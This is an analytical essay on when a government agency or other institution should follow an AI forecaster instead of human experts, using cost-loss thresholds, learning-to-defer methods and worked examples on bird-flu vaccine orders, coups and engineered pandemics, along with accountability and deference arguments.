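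People also learn from the past, so this doesn't establish that they cope better with change. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* summarizes a large retail field experiment that suggests the opposite. Automated forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the horizon was short, while human involvement improved accuracy in stable conditions over longer horizons. Grocery demand is a poor proxy for a pandemic, but the result is a reason to test Hatch's claim before relying on it.

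The tournaments have already tested a loose version of Good Judgment's proposal. Top human forecasters now use AI for research, but this hasn't given them a large lead over the best bots. Combining human and bot forecasts with a formula might work better. In spring 2026, the professionals won more often but the bots won by larger margins, which suggests that the two teams made different errors. Metaculus could use its existing data to check whether the average of the two teams' forecasts would have beaten both teams.

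The case against human adjustment is that AI forecasters are still improving and people mostly aren't. Schoenegger and colleagues compare forecasting with chess, where a human partner could make a key difference to a computer's play from about 1994 to 2004, but not after computers became much stronger. The weighting formula shows how quickly the same could happen in forecasting. With a correlation of 0.3 and errors 30% larger than the AI's, the epidemiologists deserved 32% of the weight. If the AI's errors halved and nothing else changed, they would deserve about 4%, and including them would reduce the error variance by less than 1%. An epidemiologist who still moved the forecast a third of the way toward their own view would then make it worse.

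The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because much of the remaining error comes from chance and people are already near the limit of possible accuracy. If they are right, a good human panel would still deserve substantial weight as long as its errors differed from the AI's.

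Chess also differs from epidemiology because both players can see the whole board. An epidemiologist may have a confidential laboratory report that the AI has never read, and can adjust the forecast for that report alone. Suppose such a report is five times as likely when the virus is about to spread between people as when it isn't. Multiplying the odds implied by the AI's 2% forecast by five gives a probability of about 9%. This adjustment remains useful however accurate the AI becomes, provided the AI hasn't seen the same evidence. An epidemiologist who raises the forecast to 9% because 2% feels too low has no comparable justification. If epidemiologists wrote down the reason for each change, the agency could score the two kinds of adjustment separately.

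## A rule for deciding when to defer

Weighting the epidemiologists' 15% and the AI's 2% by their likely errors gave a combined forecast of about 6%. The health agency can't decide whether to order the vaccine from that forecast alone, because the decision also depends on what the order costs and how much harm it would prevent. Once the agency has worked this out, it may find that both forecasts lead to the same decision, so it doesn't need to choose between them.

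### When a probability is high enough to act on

Meteorologists have used a simple model of such decisions since at least the 1950s. In the cost-loss model, protecting against an event costs C, and being unprotected when it happens costs L. Someone who protects pays C for certain. Someone who doesn't has an expected loss of pL, where p is the probability of the event. Protection is therefore worthwhile when

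p > C/L.

Doswell and Brooks (1998), in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*, describe a fruit grower who can spray trees with water before a frost. If spraying costs $1,000 and a frost would destroy $10,000 worth of fruit, the grower should spray whenever the chance of frost exceeds 10%, the ratio of cost to loss (C/L). NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* points out that people whose possible losses are large compared with the cost of protection should act even on a small chance of harm. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, uses C/L values from about 0.01 to 0.2 as typical for severe weather. Decisions about disasters thus tend to depend on small probabilities, which are the hardest to test.

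Suppose the agency's vaccine order costs $400 million. If the virus began to spread, the agency could still order vaccine then, so L is only the extra harm that ordering early would prevent. If that is $5 billion, the threshold C/L is 8%. The epidemiologists' forecast is above it, while the crowd's 5%, the AI's 2% and the combined 6% are below. If ordering early would prevent $40 billion of harm, the threshold is 1% and every forecast is above it. If it would prevent only $2 billion, the threshold is 20% and every forecast is below it. The agency should estimate C/L before it debates which forecaster to trust, because the forecasters' disagreement matters only if the threshold falls between their forecasts.

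At a threshold of 8%, the agency should order if the epidemiologists' estimate deserves at least 46% of the weight in an average with the AI's. The two possible mistakes have similar average costs, $350 million for waiting when the true risk is 15% and $300 million for ordering when it is 2%.

Some decisions hardly depend on the forecast. Doswell and Brooks note that severe thunderstorm warnings usually come less than an hour ahead, too late to save a crop from hail. A farmer can insure the crop, but whether that makes sense depends on how often hail falls in the area. Similarly, whether a country should build a permanent vaccine factory depends more on how often pandemics occur than on anyone's forecast for this year.

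### Why the more accurate forecaster can be the worse one to follow

Suppose protection costs 1 and an unprotected event costs 50. Over 1,000 periods there are 20 events, and a government protects itself whenever its forecaster warns:

| | AI forecaster | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Events caught | 12 | 16 |
| Events missed | 8 | 4 |
| False alarms | 10 | 100 |
| Periods called correctly | 98.2% | 89.6% |
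| Cost of protection | 22 | 116 |
| Loss from missed events | 400 | 200 |
| Total cost | 422 | 316 |

The AI makes far fewer mistakes than the expert. Its Brier score is 0.018 and the expert's is 0.104 (lower is better), counting a warning as a forecast of 100% and silence as 0%. Yet following the AI costs a third more, because it misses more events and each miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm. The AI would be the better choice if a missed event cost less than 23.5 times as much as protection. Following either one costs far less than never protecting or always protecting, each of which would cost 1,000.

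This doesn't prove that the government should keep the expert, because the AI's threshold for warning may just be too high. If the AI gives probabilities, the government can lower the threshold. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, describes the trade-off between misses and false alarms with a curve along which the odds ratio, a measure of skill, stays constant. The odds ratio is the odds of a warning before an event divided by the odds of a warning when no event follows. It is (12/8) / (10/970), or about 146, for the AI and about 35 for the expert.

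If the AI kept the same odds ratio while warning more readily, it could miss only one or two events, raise about 75 false alarms and reduce the total loss to about 170. The expert's lowest possible total would be about 303. But the AI might have given the eight events it missed the same 0.1% probability it gave hundreds of quiet periods. Lowering the threshold would then add many false alarms for each event caught. The government can find out only by checking how often events followed the AI's low-probability forecasts.

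For rarer events, a warning system has to be much better to be worth following. Let r stand for C/L and s for how often the event happens. Stephenson shows that when s is below r, warnings beat never acting only if

(share of events caught) / (share of quiet periods with a false alarm) > [r / (1 − r)] × [(1 − s) / s].

With the agency's threshold of 8%, this ratio must exceed 2.8 if the event has a 3% chance each year, and 87 if it has a 0.1% chance.

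These calculations minimize the average loss, but a government may care more about avoiding a ruinous one. In Stephenson's example of daily frost forecasts for a month, the average loss is lowest with false alarms on 8% of the frost-free days, while the loss in an unusually bad month is lowest with false alarms on 23% of them. An agency that fears a catastrophe more than a steady expense could reasonably follow a forecaster who gives more false alarms than would minimize its average loss.

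### Sending each case to the better forecaster

The agency needn't follow the same forecaster on every question. In learning to defer, a machine learning method, a model learns from past cases when to decide itself and when to pass the decision to a person. Older methods passed a case to a person whenever the model was unsure. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) pointed out that the person might be even worse at those cases. For example, a model may be bad at recognizing melanomas that lack pigment, but it should still decide if the doctor is worse.

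The rule passes on a case x when

expected loss if the person decides x < expected loss if the model decides x.

Suppose 80% of the agency's outbreak alerts come from countries with good public reporting. For these, the average loss is 2 if the AI judges the alert and 3 if the epidemiologists do. For the other 20%, the average loss is 9 with the AI and 5 with the epidemiologists. If either judged every alert, the average loss would be 3.4. Using the AI for the first group and the epidemiologists for the second reduces it to 2.6.

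*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows how to learn such a rule from past cases that each include the facts, the outcome and the expert's judgment. The expert may have information that the model lacks, and the past cases can show where it helps. Organizations often don't have such data. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) notes that methods for teams usually need every expert's answer to every case. It presents a method that needs only one expert's answer per case and that reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% in tests on financial fraud. But the tests used nine simulated fraud analysts, because large datasets with several people's judgments are scarce.

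Alves and colleagues also warn against training a model only for the cases it won't defer to an expert. It will then do badly on the rest, which matters if no expert is available. A health agency could be in this position in the middle of an outbreak, when all its epidemiologists are in the field.

Weekly flu admissions in the 50 American states provide 1,500 outcomes over a 30-week season, so an agency could learn from them when to follow an AI forecast of admissions and when to ask an expert. Pandemics are far too rare for that, so the agency has to rely on less direct evidence.

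### What the agency should check before deferring

The agency still aims to follow whichever forecaster would lead to the lower expected loss. The best evidence for choosing between them is a live record on similar questions. Similarity depends on how rare the events are, how far ahead the forecasts are made and how much of the relevant information is public.

If the agency plans to disband a panel or stop consulting a market, the AI also needs information beyond what it gets from them. Otherwise it will become less accurate once they are gone.

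An AI's overall accuracy matters less than its accuracy near the probability at which the agency would act. If that threshold is 8%, the agency should check how often events followed forecasts of, say, 4% to 12%. A forecast of 50% that should have been 70% won't change the agency's decision, but a forecast of 2% that should have been 10% will.

The AI should also be independent of other safeguards. If neighbouring countries and vaccine manufacturers rely on the same AI, the harm that an early order could prevent might be $10 billion instead of $5 billion, which would halve the threshold to 4%.

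The forecast should have little effect on the outcome, since otherwise a successful warning looks like a false alarm. Outcomes also have to arrive soon enough for staff to notice in time when the AI fails, and staff need the skill to recognize a bad forecast and the authority to stop using it.

How strict the agency should be depends on whether it uses the forecast as advice, as a default or as a trigger:

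| | Advice | Default that officials can override | Automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live record | Good results on ordinary questions | As good as the experts on similar questions, over several periods | Dozens of the events themselves |
| Information of its own | Unnecessary while the panel remains | Accurate without seeing the panel's forecasts | Accurate without seeing the panel's forecasts |
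| Behaviour near the threshold | Agency sees the forecast before any correction | Roughly known | Measured rates of misses and false alarms |
| Independence | Experts forecast before they see it | One other safeguard uses different methods | A separate system can halt the action |
| Effect on the outcome | Vendor also forecasts the outcome with and without a response | Small | Negligible |
| Noticing failure | Experts check the facts in the rationale | A named official scores the AI and the overrides | Continuous monitoring and a spending limit |

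The agency should ask the same of its experts. If neither they nor the AI has a record on rare events, the AI's lack of one is no reason to prefer the experts. The agency may then do better to look for an action that makes sense under both forecasts, so that it doesn't have to decide which is right. Suppose a manufacturer would reserve production capacity for $40 million, and this would prevent $4 billion of the $5 billion in harm. The threshold for acting falls to 1%, so the reservation is worthwhile even at the AI's 2%. At the epidemiologists' 15%, it also beats the full order, with an expected net benefit of $560 million compared with $350 million.

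Advice can also become a default without anyone deciding that it should. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, gives the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its makers didn't intend it to be used alone, but it often has been. The agency can check whether the same thing is happening by counting how often its final forecast differs from the AI's. If it almost never does, the AI is in effect the default and should meet the stricter standard.

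### Hospital admissions, a coup and an engineered pandemic

An AI forecaster could soon qualify as the default for predicting next month's hospital admissions. Suppose a hospital needs temporary nurses in busy weeks. If hiring them costs $100,000 and a shortage would cost $400,000, hiring is worthwhile when the chance of a busy week is above 25%. Busy weeks are common enough for the hospital to count misses and false alarms within a season or two. Hiring nurses doesn't change how many people fall ill, and the hospital learns within weeks whether the forecast was right. It could let the forecast trigger small hires automatically, up to a weekly limit. It should suspend the arrangement when a new variant appears or the rules for reporting cases change. It should also check that the track record belongs to the system it is buying, because the success of Google's model in the CDC's flu contest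 is not evidence that a different company's general-purpose forecaster works.

The rule is harder to apply to the risk of a coup within a year. Suppose a foreign ministry must decide whether to bring diplomats' families home from a capital. If 2% of the world's roughly 195 countries have a coup attempt each year, a decade provides about 40 events. Forty events are enough to identify a very poor forecaster but too few to measure accuracy near a low threshold. The most important evidence may be a private conversation between officers, which an embassy could hear about but an AI forecaster could not. A leaked forecast might also encourage the plotters or lead the government to arrest them.

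The ministry could reasonably let the AI decide by default which 20 countries its analysts examine closely, because examining a country unnecessarily does little harm and analysts can add a country to the list. When deciding whether to evacuate, the ministry should treat the AI's forecast as advice. It should give the AI even less weight if it wants to know whether cutting off aid would make a coup more likely. The experts Alexander interviewed in November 2026 weren't willing to guess whether AI forecasters were better or worse than an average smart person at such conditional questions.

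An engineered pandemic within a decade fails nearly every test. No forecaster has a record on such events, and the first outcome that could test a forecast may be the catastrophe itself. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the forecasts for an outbreak in 2028 ran from 0.005% to 1%. If the yearly risk stayed constant, that would be between 0.05% and 9.6% over ten years. An AI forecast of 1% for the decade would fall within that range, but there would be no evidence that it was accurate. The companies that build the base models also have an interest in the answer, because their products are among the suspected causes of the risk.

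Here the government should treat the forecast only as advice, and the size of the loss may settle the decision anyway. Suppose a $2 billion programme of DNA screening and protective equipment would prevent $5 trillion in harm from such a pandemic. Its threshold is 0.04%, which is below even the low end of that range. If the programme would prevent only $100 billion in harm, the threshold is 2% and the forecasters' disagreement matters again. The government would then learn more by asking its experts which steps an attacker would find hardest, and by having the AI forecast measurable signs that those steps are getting easier.

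### The argument from cost and speed

The July post on Astral Codex Ten argues for using AI forecasters much more widely. Hiring a team of human superforecasters can cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks, so only a few institutions do it, and only for their most important questions. Someone reading about a new charity can ask an AI forecaster over lunch how likely it is to succeed. Traders in prediction markets also exploit badly worded questions, whereas a user can ask an AI to answer the question as intended.

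The low cost and speed of AI forecasts are a good reason to use them for questions that nobody would otherwise forecast, because the alternative is usually a guess. They are a much weaker reason to replace expert judgment about high-stakes risks. Saving $50,000 on a forecast is trivial when the vaccine order costs $400 million. Speed is more valuable, for instance if an outbreak doubles every three days and a human panel needs two weeks. Even then, the agency can act on the AI's forecast at once and revise its decision when the panel reports.

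Another advantage, according to the post, is that people will accept a figure such as 11% from a machine when they would dismiss it as falsely precise from a person. For a rare risk, this is dangerous because an official may treat the AI's 2% forecast as a measurement.

In the same post, Alexander admits that he rejected the AI forecasts about a treaty to slow AI because the question was unlike those on which the systems had proved reliable. He concedes that this is "a bad look". His reason was sound, but anyone can call a question unusual after seeing an unwelcome answer. An agency should write down which questions it will trust the AI on before it asks them, and apply the same limits whether or not it likes the answer.

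### The argument for keeping people in the process

Good Judgment uses AI for tasks from writing questions to drafting reports but always keeps people involved in its work for clients. It says language models haven't matched its superforecasters in that work, though it acknowledges the sample is small. Its best example is the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures traders swung toward the view that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. Good Judgment argues that if an AI relies on market prices, its forecasts will move whenever the market does.

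That is a real weakness in a system that copies prices, but Good Judgment is relying on a single episode that it chose itself.

British public sector workers interviewed for *Fault Lines* (2026) also wanted a human to remain involved, and they reported that colleagues relied too heavily on AI output. One described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarize an assessment. The summary was badly wrong, and the client might have received the wrong care plan if the social worker hadn't read it.

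The social worker caught the error by knowing the case and reading the text. A person who lacks the time or knowledge to do that provides little protection, and in experiments, people who revise a better forecaster's answer often make it worse. The agency should therefore give its experts specific jobs, such as checking facts and adding evidence that the AI hasn't seen.

### The argument from accountability

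Other critics object to delegating some decisions to AI, however accurate it becomes. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, argue that government has a "non-delegable core" of decisions for which a human must remain answerable. They take no position on how capable AI may become, because their claim is about who must answer for a decision. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) adds that the people held responsible must have real discretion. An epidemiologist with five minutes to approve each AI forecast and managers who discourage overrides would take the blame for mistakes without a fair chance to prevent them.

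Susienka goes further and argues that someone facing life in prison or an insurer's refusal to pay for life-saving treatment deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what is at stake for them. Leaving that decision to AI would fail to respect their dignity, even if human experts agreed with the result. Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases.

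These arguments are strongest for decisions about particular people, such as whether to confine a family to its home. They are weaker for a national probability of bird flu, which isn't a decision about anyone. A minister can adopt the AI's 2%, explain why, and answer to parliament for the result, just as ministers already do with economic forecasts they couldn't have produced. A minister can be accountable even for an automatic trigger if they approve the threshold, the spending limit and the conditions for stopping it. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices fall by a set amount, under rules that people wrote and can change.

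Keeping experts in charge also leads to more deaths if their forecasts are worse than the AI's. Suppose ten dangerous outbreaks occur, the AI would miss two and the experts three, and each missed outbreak kills 5,000 people. If an official relies on the experts, 5,000 more people die, and the official is accountable for those deaths too. Engin and colleagues agree that a state which declines to use a capable system also fails the public. But this argument applies only where someone has measured how often the AI and the experts miss. That is feasible for hospital admissions, but nobody knows which would miss more pandemics.

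*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) looks to administrative law, under which legislatures hand decisions to agencies that know more than they do but limit those agencies' powers. The paper also notes that a fault, once found, may be easier to correct in an algorithm than in a person. Like an agency, an AI forecaster could have limited authority that officials can withdraw.

### Deferring to an AI as an authority

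Philosophers have also asked whether, when a source is reliably better than you on some subject, its judgment should replace your own reasons or be added to them. Preemptionism is the view that it should replace them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the main argument for applying this view to AI, which is that mixing your own judgment with a better source's will only make you less accurate.

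Preemptionists hold that the better source's forecast should replace the weaker source's. This is right only when the two sources' errors are so closely correlated that the weaker source adds nothing. Otherwise, some mixture of the two forecasts is more accurate than the better one alone, although replacement can still be safer for someone who has no idea how to weight them.

Lange proposes that people defer by default to an AI with a proven advantage, except in four situations: the question lies outside the field in which the AI has been tested, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable source disagrees, or the person has evidence the AI probably didn't consider. Lange rejects preemptionism partly because mistakes are hard to detect when an AI gives few signs of doubt, and partly because experts who stop using their own reasons may lose their skill.

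On the bird flu question, the agency should not defer to the AI, whose record comes from more ordinary events. That is reason enough, though a confidential laboratory report would be another. Lange expects few current AI systems to qualify for deference. The proposal is less helpful about what to do next, since an agency that doesn't defer still needs a probability. It could adjust the AI's forecast for the new evidence, or look for an action that doesn't require an exact figure, such as the capacity reservation.

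*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that an AI cannot be an expert in the full sense, because expertise requires understanding. It argues that a person who has learned to use the AI well can form a combined expert with it, and that this combination is what others should trust. An agency that only wants accurate forecasts may not care whether the forecaster understands viruses, though understanding could matter if the virus changes. The paper also implies that the agency should score both the AI's original forecast and the one that reaches the minister after staff have worked on it.

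### What institutions do now

Public bodies mostly use forecasts as advice, as the CDC does with its flu forecasts. For American intelligence, *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends forecasting methods that "complement and enhance, not replace" analysts' existing techniques, such as scenario planning. This recommendation covers forecasting in general, so an agency that followed it would give an AI forecaster a supporting role too.

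The RAND Forecasting Initiative, one of the main attempts to supply the US government with crowd forecasts, has closed. It and its predecessors, at Georgetown University and the University of Maryland, collected forecasts on geopolitics and technology from analysts, subject experts and the public. In May 2025, RAND (2025) still hoped to make it the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions. Its archive contains 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people, with 298 scored questions. The closure notice doesn't mention AI, so it isn't evidence that AI forecasters made the crowd unnecessary. But the closure removes a group of forecasters an agency could have compared with an AI on new questions. The archive can't fully replace them, because the answers are now public and may be in the training data of any model an agency wants to test.

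The law requires human oversight for some uses of AI, but probably not for a national epidemic forecast. The European Union's AI Act provides for people who understand automation bias to oversee the systems it classes as high-risk, with the power to override them. Its list includes systems for emergency patient triage and for decisions about public benefits, but not epidemic forecasting as such. European data protection law also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect an individual. That could cover an order confining someone to their home, but probably not a vaccine purchase for forty million people. A health agency that wanted a forecast to trigger the purchase would mainly have to check its founding law and budget rules, which normally specify who may spend the money.
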